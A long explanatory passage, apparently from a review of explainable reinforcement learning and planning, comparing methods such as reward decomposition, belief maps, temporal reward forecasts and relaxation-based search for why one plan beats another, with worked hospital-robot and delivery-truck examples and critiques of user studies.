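If the required improvement is tiny, the program may find an alternative route almost identical to the robot's own, which teaches the user little. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore suggest aiming for a larger improvement and allowing routes that fall short of it, with a penalty. They leave open how to set the target and the penalty.

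The program may also choose an alternative that the questioner didn't have in mind. Suppose the hospital has a third route that takes 7 minutes, with 0.15 expected collisions. If the program looks for a route at least a minute faster than the corridor, it will pick this one, because it has fewer collisions than the ward. But no exchange rate between minutes and collisions makes it the best of the three. It beats the corridor only if avoiding a collision is worth less than about 7 minutes of travel, and it beats the ward only if avoiding one is worth more than 60. The nurse would learn why the robot rejected a route it wouldn't have taken under any weights, but would learn nothing about the ward. Sukkerd and colleagues mention that a user's question could set the target instead, which would help here.

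### An experiment with 99 people

To test the explanations, Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. They excluded seven who gave invalid answers to check questions. Each participant received a set of prices, such as $1 per second of travel time. For each of three buildings, they decided whether a robot's proposed delivery route was the best one available by those prices and rated their confidence from 0 to 4. In half of the study's scenarios, the robot had planned with the participant's prices, and in the other half with different ones.

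The 49 people in the control group saw the route on a map with its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. The 50 in the other group also saw one to three alternatives, with the explanation of each trade-off.

The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.03 to 7.12. In their discussion, Sukkerd and colleagues describe this as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but odds aren't probabilities. Their fitted model implies the following chances for a typical participant and question:

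| The robot planned with | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's prices | 68% | 89% |
| Different prices | 44% | 75% |

These are still large gains, especially when the robot's priorities were wrong for the user. In those cases, people who saw no explanations did slightly worse than chance, but were about as confident as when the priorities matched. The explanations raised confidence by 0.42 points on average.

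The higher accuracy is stronger evidence than the higher confidence. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to work out a game agent's goal from four kinds of explanation. They were generally overconfident, and their ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy.

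Even the gain in accuracy may have come simply from seeing the alternatives. People who saw them could use a calculator to work out what each one cost and check whether any was cheaper than the robot's route, while people in the control group had to find alternatives on the map themselves. The experiment therefore shows that it helps to receive good alternatives with their consequences, but not that the sentences about trade-offs add anything. Participants also had to judge whether a route suited a set of prices, which is useful for deciding whether to accept a plan, but they didn't have to explain why the robot had chosen it.

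### Who decides what counts as a component

The components must add up to the total reward, but this rules out very little. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* points out that any MDP has "an endless array of different decompositions", many of them uninteresting. The hospital's designer could put half of every reward into one component and half into another. The corridor would then be better by 1 on both components, which is correct but doesn't help explain the choice.

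Less obvious choices of components can mislead. If the designer combines time and collisions into "running costs", the corridor scores −8 and the ward −10. The corridor is then better by 2 on running costs and equal on delivery, which hides the trade-off between time and collisions. The minimal sufficient explanation also depends on these choices. If the designer splits collisions into two components worth 3 each, both are needed to outweigh the 4 for time, so the explanation contains two reasons instead of one.

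*Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* proposes choosing components that an agent can earn independently of one another. This excludes the two halves, since an agent that earns one always earns the other. But the criterion doesn't depend on which distinctions matter to the person asking.

In practice, the designer usually chooses the components. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, trained a robot arm to pick up cubes rather than bowls, in a fixed order of colours, with one reward component for colour and one for shape. They gave the component values to a language model, which could then explain, for example, that the arm preferred a blue cube to a red one because the blue cube had a higher value for colour. They left a systematic way of choosing the components to future work.

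Their example contains a sign error. The selected blue cube had a higher value for shape than another blue cube, 0.516 against 0.426, but the prompt given to the language model listed the difference as −0.09 instead of +0.09. With that error, the component differences add up to −0.11, although the selected cube's total was 0.07 higher. Comparing the sum of the component differences with the difference in totals takes seconds and would have caught the error.

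In 2025, researchers also began using language models to name the components. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a language model the code for an agent's reward. The model identifies the meaningful parts and rewrites the code to return each one separately. They test this on an agent that controls two pumps to keep the water in two tanks at set levels. The reward penalizes each tank's deviation from its set level and, less heavily, abrupt changes to the pumps.

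Kim and colleagues then simulate the trained agent to estimate how much of each kind of reward it will receive. Decomposition normally requires the designer to know the components before training starts, but with a simulator, an engineer can add them to an existing agent. The approach works best where the code already has separate terms, as it does for the tanks. The 97% accuracy that Kim and colleagues report measures how often the system matched a question to the right explanation tool, not how good the components were. A program can check that the new components add up to the old reward, but a person has to judge whether the components' names are misleading.

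### The kind of reward, but not the place or the cause

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several projects that combine reward decomposition with other methods of explanation. One reason to combine them is that a reward component shows what the agent stands to gain or lose, but not what in its surroundings leads to the gain or loss. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. They address it by training a filter for each component that keeps only the parts of the agent's input relevant to that kind of reward.

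The game study in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* shows the gap in practice. The agent's reward had six components, all for damage to forts, towns and cities. The agent's own health was crucial to one decision but wasn't a component. Participants had to predict what the agent would attack, and everyone who saw the component values without maps of the agent's attention got it wrong. On the study's overall measure of understanding, only the group with both the values and the maps scored significantly higher than the group with neither. But on three of the 14 decisions, the people with both made the worst predictions, and some complained of confusion.

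In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) try to connect the reward components to behaviour for agents with several objectives. They cut recordings of an agent into short segments and group similar ones. They then train one copy of the agent on all the segments and other copies with one group left out each time, and compare how much reward the copies get on each objective. If a copy trained without a simulated runner's long leaps uses less energy but runs more slowly, the leaps are part of how the agent trades energy for speed. This explains more than naming speed and energy does, but it explains the agent's general style, not why it chose A rather than B at a particular moment. It also relies on smaller copies that only imitate the original agent.

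Decomposition also assumes that the agent acts on the total. This is true of a planner that picks the action with the highest Q-value, but may not be true of agents built on language models. Luo and Pan (2026) found in *Represented but Not Used* that such agents can hold useful information about the value of their actions without reliably choosing by it. When they altered the internal signal they had read the values from, the agents' choices changed only slightly and inconsistently. Splitting those values into components could accurately describe what the agent represents and still not explain what it did.

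The hospital robot acts on the total reward, so the components of that reward are real reasons for the detour. But a porter who hears that collisions outweighed the time saved still doesn't know whether to clear the ward door or the space by the lift. To make collisions at each place a separate component, the designer would have had to suspect both places before anyone asked.

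## Tracing the difference to future states and times

To tell the porter which place to clear, the engineer has to split the 6 points for collisions by where and when the robot expects to lose them.

### The reward difference as a sum over futures

Suppose the reward at each step depends only on the state the agent reaches, and write it r(x) for state x. The Q-value formula contains the value of the next state, which is in turn an expected reward plus another discounted value, and so on. Replacing every value in this way leaves only rewards and the chances of earning them:

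Q(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ Σₓ Pₜ(x | a) × r(x)

Here Pₜ(x | a) is the probability that the agent is in state x after t steps if it takes action a now and then follows its own policy. The fact and the foil have the same rewards and differ only in these probabilities, so subtracting one Q-value from the other gives:

Q(s, A) − Q(s, B) = Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ Σₓ [ Pₜ(x | A) − Pₜ(x | B) ] × r(x)

Each term is the discounted difference in the probability of being in a certain state at a certain time, multiplied by the reward there. The term is zero if the state is equally likely at that time under both actions or has no reward. The sum may grow without limit unless the task ends at some point or the discount factor is below 1. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* proves a more general version in which the reward can also depend on the action and the previous state.

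The hospital delivery has no discounting, so timing doesn't affect the total. For each state, the engineer can add up the probabilities across all the minutes to get the expected number of times the robot reaches it.

| What the robot reaches | Reward each time | Expected times, corridor (A) | Expected times, ward (B) | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The end of a minute's driving | −1 | 8 | 4 | −4 |
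| A collision at the ward door | −30 | 0 | 0.2 | +6 |
| A collision by the lift | −30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The nurses' station, with the medicine | +20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | | +2 |

Arriving at the station counts in two rows because it also ends a minute of driving. In the hospital where trolleys stand by the lift, the two collision rows swap their numbers, so the porter knows which place to clear. A 0.2 chance of hitting a trolley and a 0.1 chance of hitting a patient gave the same Q-value, but the table distinguishes them because it lists probability and penalty in separate columns.

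An engineer can calculate the probabilities in such a table from a small, accurate model, but for other agents they have to come from simulation or training. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* found that most methods that explain an action by its expected outcome describe future states (16 works), while 10 describe future rewards.

### Simulating both futures

*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) describes an early method that simulates the consequences of the agent's policy and of the user's alternative. The agent crosses a grid from the bottom left to the top right, past a forest, traps and a monster. A user might ask why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up.

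The program turns this foil into a policy by adding a bonus to the agent's Q-values for the actions the user suggested. The bonus fades as the simulated agent gets further from where it started, so the agent gradually returns to its original policy. This is a compromise between forcing B for a single step and following the user's policy for the whole task. A setting controls how long the user's suggestion influences the agent.

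The program then runs both policies for a fixed number of steps. Classifiers translate each state and action into terms the user knows, such as being next to the forest or falling into a trap, and mark each outcome as good or bad. The answer lists the consequences that appear only on the agent's path. A longer version also lists those that appear only on the foil's.

Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations and asked which helped them more. Most preferred explanations that covered a whole policy rather than one action, and that gave plenty of information. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect the best single action was usually too obvious in this grid to need explaining. The survey recorded preferences and didn't test understanding.

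When outcomes are uncertain, the program can follow the most probable one at each step, but in the hospital this would produce a misleading explanation. The ward door is clear four times out of five, so on the most probable trip through the ward, the robot takes four minutes and hits nothing, while the corridor takes eight. The nurse would hear that the robot chose a slower route with no advantage.

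Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in general terms in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*. They also criticize the method for needing a fully known model of the task, which is a little unfair because van der Waa and colleagues allow for a learned one. In 2025, Kim and colleagues, whose system uses a language model to name reward components, adopted van der Waa and colleagues' approach to split Q-values over time. The approach is most reliable when chance has little effect on what happens.

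### Recording what the agent expects

A simulation also shows what would happen, which may differ from what the agent expected when it chose. Suppose the hospital moved the trolleys last month and the robot hasn't learned of it. A simulation of the real hospital contains no collisions, but the robot still takes the corridor because it expects them.

In 2020 Yau and colleagues, having argued that Q-values alone can't reveal the expected future, proposed recording it while the agent learns. Alongside each Q-value, the agent keeps a "belief map", H(s, a), which holds the discounted number of times it expects to be in each state and take each action there. In Q-learning, a common training method, an agent that takes action a in state s, receives r and lands in s′ adjusts its estimate of Q(s, a). The belief map gets a matching adjustment:

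Q(s, a) moves toward r + γ Q(s′, a\*)

H(s, a) moves toward 1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a\*)

Here a\* is the action in s′ with the highest Q-value, and 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 for the present state and action and 0 everywhere else. The second line replaces the reward in the first with a count of the present visit. If both tables start at zero and move by the same fraction each time, then at every stage of training the Q-value exactly equals the sum of the map's entries, each multiplied by its reward. Yau and colleagues prove this by induction. If the sum and the Q-value agree before an update, they agree after it, because both move the same fraction of the way toward targets that also agree.

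The proof requires a fixed reward for each state and action. In blackjack, the reward for sticking depends on the dealer's cards, so Yau and colleagues had to add separate states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing.

Two actions can be compared by subtracting one action's map from the other's. In one test problem, a taxi has to find a passenger, pick them up and drive them to a destination. At the start of a trip, the map shows several overlapping routes, which narrow to the shortest path as the taxi gets closer. In one state, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two different but equally good routes. In another, the map for the second-best action showed the taxi stuck where it was. The two actions' Q-values would have been equal in the first case and different in the second, but they would not have shown the routes in either.

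Belief maps also include an agent's mistaken expectations. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack player well and another on a small, fixed set of past games. The second player's map showed that it stopped taking cards too early because it expected to go bust more often than the well-trained player did. Although this expectation was mistaken, it correctly explains the player's choice because the player acted on it.

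The maps take a lot of storage. The taxi problem has 500 states and 6 actions, which makes 3,000 Q-values. A full belief map for each Q-value would need 3,000 entries, or nine million in total. Yau and colleagues say their method works best on small problems that are easy to draw. For larger ones they trained a neural network to approximate the maps, but then the guarantee no longer holds, and the taxi's contrastive maps were noticeably fuzzier. They suggest recording expected visits to a few concepts that people understand instead of to every state.

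### When the rewards arrive

A belief map adds up visits over the whole future, so it loses the order of events. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that predict when rewards will arrive, but not which states they will visit. These agents output a list of the rewards expected at each of the next N steps, with a final entry for all later rewards. The entries add up to the Q-value.

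In the introductory example, a drone can fly down and collect four coins worth 1 each, one after another, or fly up to a treasure chest worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.52 for down and 3.26 for up. Split by time step, the discounted rewards are 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 for down and 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26 for up. Both routes earn 4 before discounting, so down has the higher Q-value only because three of the four coins come earlier than the treasure would.

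An agent learns the list much as it learns a Q-value. It updates the first entry toward the reward it has just received, and each later entry toward the discounted prediction one place earlier in the next state's list. Towers and colleagues retrained existing agents for three Atari video games this way. The new agents scored about as well as the old ones, though training ran roughly 10% slower.

Towers and colleagues also compared two actions in Seaquest, a game about a submarine that shoots at targets. The difference between the two lists of rewards had one spike up and one down, close together, and then stayed near zero. They interpret this as a choice between firing now and doing nothing. If the submarine waits, it fires a moment later and earns the same reward slightly late, so the choice hardly matters in the long run. Because the lists contain only rewards, they had to infer the shooting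 from their knowledge of the game. The caption on their plot also labels the actions as left and right rather than waiting and firing, so either the caption or the text gives the wrong pair.

The same list for the hospital robot has a similar weakness. Suppose the robot passes the lift after one minute and reaches the ward door after two.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
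| Corridor (A) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 19 | 12 |
| Ward (B) | −1 | −7 | −1 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A minus B | 0 | +6 | 0 | −20 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +19 | +2 |

The loss of 6 appears in minute 2, or in minute 1 if the trolleys are by the lift. But the largest numbers, −20 and +19, come mostly from the delivery, which the robot makes whichever route it takes, with only a four-minute difference in timing. Someone who looked for the largest numbers would wrongly conclude that the choice was about the medicine. A loss of 6 in minute 2 could also equally come from a small bump that is certain to happen or a serious crash that rarely happens.

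Ruggeri and colleagues deal with this by predicting the probability of named events at each future step. If the events don't overlap, cover everything that can happen and each have a fixed reward, multiplying each probability by its event's reward gives back the Q-value, split by time and event. They tested the method on a taxi that can run out of fuel. It earns 10 for picking up the passenger and 20 for dropping them off, and loses 1 for each move and 100 for an empty tank. One move in ten fails because of traffic but still burns fuel.

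In one state, the taxi drives south rather than going east to refuel first. The forecasts give it about a 0.5 chance of running out of fuel at step 6 if it goes south, but a comparable risk one step earlier if it goes east. South is better because the taxi reaches the passenger and the destination sooner and, by skipping the petrol station, makes fewer moves. Neither the reward difference nor the size of the fuel penalty would have ruled out carelessness about fuel as the explanation.

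The method also handles bi-factual questions, which compare two events that both happened. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi goes straight for the passenger and expects to pick them up at step 4 or 5. With 9 units, it refuels first and expects to pick them up around step 18 or later. Comparing the two forecasts shows how one unit of fuel changed the taxi's plans.

Ruggeri and colleagues checked the predictions against exact calculations and concluded from the small average errors that the explanations are reliable. But for five of the six events, the largest errors were bigger for actions the taxi would not choose than for those it would. For the probability of a move, the largest error averaged 0.78 across ten training runs for unchosen actions and 0.28 for chosen ones. A contrastive answer nearly always involves an action the agent didn't choose, so the part about the foil needs more checking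 than the part about the fact.

### Keeping only what differs

The 2026 paper *Counterfactual Quotient Models* proposes predicting only how the actions' futures differ, and shows how to train a network to do it. The training program copies the simulator's state once for each action and runs every copy with the same random events and later actions. It then subtracts the average outcome from each outcome, so anything the copies share cancels before the network is trained on the results. With separate random events, the shared part would add twice its variance to every comparison.

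For the hospital, such a model might learn that the corridor adds four minutes and removes 0.2 collisions at the ward door, and learn nothing about the delivery. The engineer can then calculate the reward difference for any reward based on minutes and collisions, without retraining the model. Pairing the runs wouldn't reduce the number needed to estimate the 0.2, because the trolley affects only the ward route and nothing in the corridor run cancels its effect.

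The paper tests the method on four simulated bodies and compares it with a network of the same size that predicts the whole next observation. The score is how often each network picks the best first action for a reward that is new to it.

| Simulated body | Differences only | Whole future | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart balancing a pole | 99.98% | 25% | 33% |
| Reaching arm | 96% | 26% | 20% |
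| Running cheetah | 64% | 27% | 20% |
| Walker | 31% | 30% | 20% |

The test favored the method because its designers mixed 64 drifting signals that no action affects into everything the networks observed. Even so, the method had almost no advantage for the walker, which had the most complicated movements. The rewards were random combinations of the observed quantities over 12 steps, not the usual goals of these tasks.

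The model's explanations are limited because it adds up outcomes over the 12 steps, which loses their timing, and tracks only quantities that the designer chose in advance. It doesn't track collisions at the ward door, for example, unless the designer has included a count of them. It also needs a simulator that can return to exactly the same state, which a real hospital can't do.

### Videos, reward bars or both

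Most people find expected visits and signed differences hard to follow. *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023) shows the two futures as video instead. Its program, Contrastive Highlights, runs the agent and at each state also tries the agent's second-best action, then follows the agent's policy for a few steps. The viewer sees both outcomes side by side. The program selects the moments where the agent's values for the last state on each path differ most.

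Two studies compared these videos with reward decomposition, shown as bars, and with the two together. In the first, 90 people each saw one kind of explanation for three agents. In the second, 50 people saw all three kinds, each with a different agent. For pairs of reward components, participants decided which one the agent prioritized, or whether it gave them equal priority. In both studies, participants did significantly better with both videos and bars than with only one of them.

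A fuller paper by the same researchers, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023), describes what appear to be the same studies, with a control group added and the method renamed COViz. The three agents drove a car on a motorway and received rewards for changing lanes, going fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, but in different proportions. The first study had 115 participants and the second had 49, not counting people excluded for failing an attention check or rushing.

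| What participants saw | Correct answers, study 1 | Correct answers, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of the agent, no explanation | 31% | Not tested |
| Side-by-side videos | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Videos and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The second study always showed the combination last, so practice may have helped participants with it, but the first study didn't have this problem and its result was nearly the same. The difference between videos alone and bars alone was not significant in either study. Although the combination worked best, 26 of the 49 participants in the second study ranked it last, and one called it too confusing, while 28 ranked the videos first.

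The task was to work out an agent's general preferences, which is easier to score than an explanation of one choice but is a different thing. The program also chose the foil, so nobody had their own question answered. Taking the second-best action sometimes made no visible difference. When Amitai and colleagues tried choosing moments by the gap in Q-values, the car usually went straight back to its original path, and the two videos were almost identical. They suggest making the agent take several alternative actions in a row instead of one.

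In the hospital example, showing the nurse a single video would have the same fault as showing the most probable path. Four out of five such videos would show the robot passing through the ward door without trouble, so the nurse would usually not see what the problem was.

### Rewards that move

Attributing the reward difference to particular times assumes that the rewards have a natural place in time, but designers can move them without changing what the agent does. To speed up learning, they often add small rewards for progress, a technique called reward shaping. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* how to do this without changing which policy is best. The designer assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every state. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward:

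F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains potential on entering a state and gives it back on leaving. Over a whole task that starts in s₀, the extras add up like this:

[ γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) ] + γ[ γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) ] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The potentials of all states between the first and the last cancel. If the potential is zero where the task ends, every Q-value in s₀ falls by Φ(s₀), so the difference between any two actions' Q-values stays the same. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that an agent gets the same benefit from adding Φ(s) to its initial Q-values instead of receiving the extra rewards.

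Adding potentials does change the times at which one action gains on the other. Suppose a robot can pick up a full box (A) or a half-full one (B), and deliver it in the next step. Picking up earns nothing, delivery earns 5 for the full box and 3 for the half-full one, and there is no discounting. The designer then gives the state of holding the full box a potential of 2 and every other state a potential of 0.

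| | Step 1: pick up | Step 2: deliver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original rewards | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B, original rewards | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A minus B, original rewards | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| A, with shaping | 0 + 2 = 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 |
| B, with shaping | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A minus B, with shaping | +2 | 0 | +2 |

Under the original rewards, A's whole advantage comes at delivery, whereas with shaping it all comes at pick-up. Each statement is correct for its own reward function, and the robot picks up the full box in both cases.

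In the hospital, shaping can hide whether the trolleys are at the ward door or by the lift. If the trolleys are at the ward door, as in the original example, and the space by the lift is given a potential of −6, the robot loses 6 on reaching the lift and gets it back at the ward door, where it still expects to lose 6 to collisions. Its expected rewards for the ward route, minute by minute, become −7, −1, −1 and 19. These are the same as for the hospital with trolleys by the lift and no shaping, so a porter who trusted them would clear the space by the lift instead of the ward door.

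*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) describes another change that leaves every Q-value unchanged. A designer can shift reward between the possible results of an action if the expected reward stays the same. At the ward door, the robot loses 30 only if there is a trolley. A flat penalty of 6 for reaching the door has the same expected value, but the loss is then attributed to reaching the door rather than to the collision, much like the extra penalty that a designer had to use in the classical version of the task.

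One response is to choose a standard form of the reward before explaining anything. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) treats all rewards that differ only by potential shaping as equivalent, and searches among them for one that is easy to interpret. This makes answers more consistent, but the choice is still a convention. As long as the policy and the hospital stay the same, rewriting the rewards doesn't change the robot's 0.2 chance of hitting a trolley at the ward door, so an engineer can give the porter a more stable explanation by reporting that chance along with the 6.

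### The same futures from different causes

The porter now knows where the robot predicts collisions, but not why. The kitchen may leave its trolleys at the door at mealtimes. Or the door may be too narrow for the robot to steer round a trolley that would be harmless elsewhere. The robot may also have no action for waiting, or have learned to drive straight on. Each of these causes would produce the same 0.2 in the same row of the table, but the remedies differ, from talking to the kitchen staff to updating the robot's software.

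The same limitation applies to the two delivery trucks. Comparing their journeys shows that the ten-minute gap comes from the first leg, which takes 20 minutes instead of 10 because the ordinary truck delivers the meat first. The comparison doesn't show why it does so, because the truck would make the same journey whether the meat would spoil on the shorter route or the bridge was too weak. To find out which reason applies, the engineer has to change the planning problem, for example by letting the meat keep all day, and run the planner again. If the gap disappears, the risk of the meat spoiling was the reason.

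## Finding the features of the problem that cause the difference

The ten-minute gap between the two trucks disappears if the meat keeps all day, so spoilage causes the gap. But an engineer has to think of spoilage before running that test. In 2024, Krarup and colleagues described a program that searches for the cause automatically. It relaxes parts of the planning problem until the original plan and the foil plan are equally good, then reports the relaxed parts as the cause of the difference.

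### Two reasons for the same ten minutes

The refrigerated truck delivers the cereals first and needs 25 minutes. The ordinary truck has to deliver the meat first, because the meat spoils at minute 22, so it needs 35 minutes. If the program removes spoilage from the model, the ordinary truck can also deliver the cereals first, and both trucks need 25 minutes. The user can conclude that the ordinary truck would have done just as well if the meat didn't spoil.

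In the version where the meat keeps but the bridge is too weak for the ordinary truck, a different change closes the gap:

| What the program removes | Refrigerated truck | Ordinary truck, if the meat spoils | Ordinary truck, if the bridge is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 35 | 35 |
| Spoilage | 25 | 25 | 35 |
| The bridge's weight limit | 25 | 35 | 25 |

The program makes each change in both the original problem and the problem that requires the ordinary truck. Suppose every trip ended with ten minutes of paperwork, so that the refrigerated truck's plan took 35 minutes and the ordinary truck's took 45. Removing the paperwork from both problems leaves the gap at ten minutes, so the paperwork doesn't cause it. If the program removed the paperwork only from the ordinary truck's problem, both plans would take 35 minutes, and the paperwork would seem to cause the gap.

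### What the program may change

A relaxed problem must be an abstraction of the original, meaning that it allows every plan the original allowed and possibly more. Krarup and colleagues define this precisely by treating a planning problem as a map of states, with an arrow for every action that leads from one state to another. Each state on the original map must have a counterpart on the abstraction's map, and each arrow on a path from the start to the goal must have a matching arrow between the corresponding states. The abstraction must also permit any timing that the original permitted.

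Relaxing a problem therefore never makes the best plan worse, because the old plan is still available. But deleting something from a model doesn't always relax it. Suppose that driving out of a loading bay makes "the bay is occupied" false, and that another truck may enter only when the bay is not occupied. If the program deleted this effect of driving out, the bay would stay occupied, and plans that send in another truck afterwards would stop working.

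Krarup and colleagues prove that four kinds of change always give an abstraction:

| What the program relaxes | Example | Both trucks then need |
|---|---|---|
| A kind of fact, everywhere in the model | Whether a truck is refrigerated | 25 minutes |
| A precondition | The meat must be fresh on delivery | 25 minutes |
| An event at a fixed time | The meat spoils at minute 22; now the planner chooses when | 25 minutes |
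| How long an action takes | Driving may take any positive time | Almost no time |

Abstraction had already been used to explain why a problem has no solution. In *Why Couldn't You do that?*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019) remove facts from such a problem until a planner can solve it. They list the subgoals that every plan for the simplified problem must reach, then look for the first one that can't be reached once the facts are restored. In their example, a user wants one taxi for four people, and the explanation is that no taxi may hold three passengers under a new city rule. Krarup and colleagues also cover foils that work but cost more, and they relax durations, preconditions and timed events as well as facts.

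### Trying one change, then two

The program uses breadth-first search. It tries each change alone, then every pair, then every set of three, and so on. Each time, it solves both relaxed problems and compares their costs. It can stop as soon as the costs differ by less than a bound the user sets, or keep looking for the best answer. Krarup and colleagues prefer the smallest set of changes and, among sets of equal size, the one that alters the cost of the original plan least.

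They tested the program on six problems, with a bound of 2 and a four-hour limit. Two were delivery problems. The other four involved a planetary rover or a satellite that takes pictures, each with one foil that had no valid plan and one that the paper classes as merely worse.

| Problem | Single changes available | Time to first answer | Time to best answer | Sets that closed the gap, of those tried |
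|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 21 | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 489 of 585 |
| Delivery with two drivers | 25 | 4 minutes | 23 minutes | 307 of 868 |
| Rover, worse plan | 64 | 9 minutes | 30 minutes | 33 of 178 |
| Rover, no plan | 64 | 2 hours 52 minutes | 2 hours 52 minutes | 10 of 350 |
| Satellite, worse plan | 22 | 7 minutes | 7 minutes | 11 of 52 |
| Satellite, no plan | 22 | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 26 of 52 |

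Most of these times are close to whole multiples of the planner's time limit for each problem. The satellite answers, for example, took almost exactly two and three times the limit of 140 seconds. The planner evidently used all the time it had on nearly every attempt, so the time needed for an explanation depends mainly on how many problems the program has to solve. Krarup and colleagues accept that nearly three hours is too long for a conversation, but they point out that ground teams spend several hours planning a single day for a rover and could wait that long.

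The slowest answer is also not very informative. The foil took away the rover's ability to sample soil and rock, and the program's answer was to remove the requirement that a rover be equipped to sample them. This is close to "because of the constraint you added", which Krarup and colleagues set out to avoid. The program can't detect that an answer restates the user's constraint when the model expresses it in different terms.

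### Convergence and perturbation

The program could also make the trucks equal by removing the drive time from the depot to the meat customer instead of removing spoilage. Both trucks would then deliver the meat first and finish in 15 minutes. *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles et al., 2026) defines two measures for choosing between such answers.

Let C_A be the cost of the original plan and C_B the cost of the foil plan. Let C′_A and C′_B be the costs of the best plans for the same two problems after a change. Then:

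Convergence = 1 − |C′_A − C′_B| / |C_A − C_B|

Perturbation = |C_A − C′_A| / C_A

Convergence is the share of the gap that the change closes. Perturbation is the proportion by which the change alters the cost of the original plan.

| Change | Refrigerated truck | Ordinary truck | Convergence | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meat doesn't spoil | 25 | 25 | 1 − 0/10 = 1 | 0/25 = 0 |
| The drive from the depot to the meat customer takes no time | 15 | 15 | 1 − 0/10 = 1 | 10/25 = 0.4 |

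Removing spoilage and making the drive instant each close the whole gap, but spoilage is the better explanation because removing it leaves the refrigerated truck's plan unchanged. Krarup and colleagues argue that an explanation should alter the original problem as little as possible, because that problem is the best available description of the world. Making the drive instant alters it so much that the refrigerated truck would no longer follow the plan the user asked about.

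Spoilage is also the better explanation under Lipton's Difference Condition. The road to the meat customer is equally long for both trucks, yet the refrigerated truck avoids it. Only the ordinary truck has to carry meat that spoils. The road's length explains the extra minutes, but not why the ordinary truck can't avoid that road.

### Where the two measures mislead

The low score for the long road depends on removing the whole drive. If the drive to the meat customer took 10 minutes instead of 20, the ordinary truck would need 10 + 15 = 25 minutes, and so would the refrigerated truck on either route. Convergence would be 1 and perturbation 0, the same as for spoilage. The program doesn't find this change because it lets the planner choose any duration, and a planner that minimizes time will choose the shortest.

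Removing a cause completely can also make the right answer look worse than it is. In the classical version of the hospital task, the corridor costs 8 and the ward costs 4 plus a penalty of 6 for trolleys. Without the penalty, the ward costs 4, so a robot free to choose also goes through the ward. Both plans then cost 4, which gives a convergence of 1 but a perturbation of 4/8 = 0.5. The trolleys are the reason for the detour, yet removing them disturbs the original plan more than removing a road did in the delivery problem.

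Lowering the penalty to 4 would make both routes cost 8, with a convergence of 1 and a perturbation of 0. This change is also more useful to the nurse because it shows how much the trolleys would have to improve. An engineer using the program would have to add partial changes like this by hand.

Krarup and colleagues state that neither fraction can be greater than 1, so convergence should never be negative. That limit holds for perturbation but not for convergence. Suppose the refrigerated truck had to cool down for five minutes before it left. Its plan would take 30 minutes, and the gap would be 5 minutes. Removing the cooling would widen the gap to 10 minutes, so convergence would be 1 − 10/5 = −1. A negative score would be worth reporting because it identifies something that counted against the agent's choice, as the extra four minutes counted against the corridor.

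If the foil has no plan, the formula needs an invented cost for it. Krarup and colleagues use the original cost plus a "suitably large" number, one that exceeds the cost of any real plan. Suppose a large truck has no refrigeration and is too heavy for the direct road to the meat customer. It can't deliver the meat in time, so the foil has no plan. Removing the weight limit lets it deliver the meat first in 35 minutes, which is still ten minutes too slow. If the added number is 1,000, convergence is 1 − 10/1,025, or about 0.99. Almost any change that makes an impossible foil possible will score close to 1, so for these foils it is only useful to check whether the score is exactly 1.

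### How people explain the same kind of gap

Krarup and colleagues tested whether people explain differences between plans in this way. They recruited 20 adults, with occupations ranging from software engineer to carer, through Prolific, a website for online studies. Each participant saw four planning problems, described in words and pictures, and the best plan for each. The problems were about deliveries, a satellite, building houses and a rover. Participants then answered two questions per problem. Each question added a constraint, and participants had to explain why the new plan was worse or, in three cases, why no plan existed.

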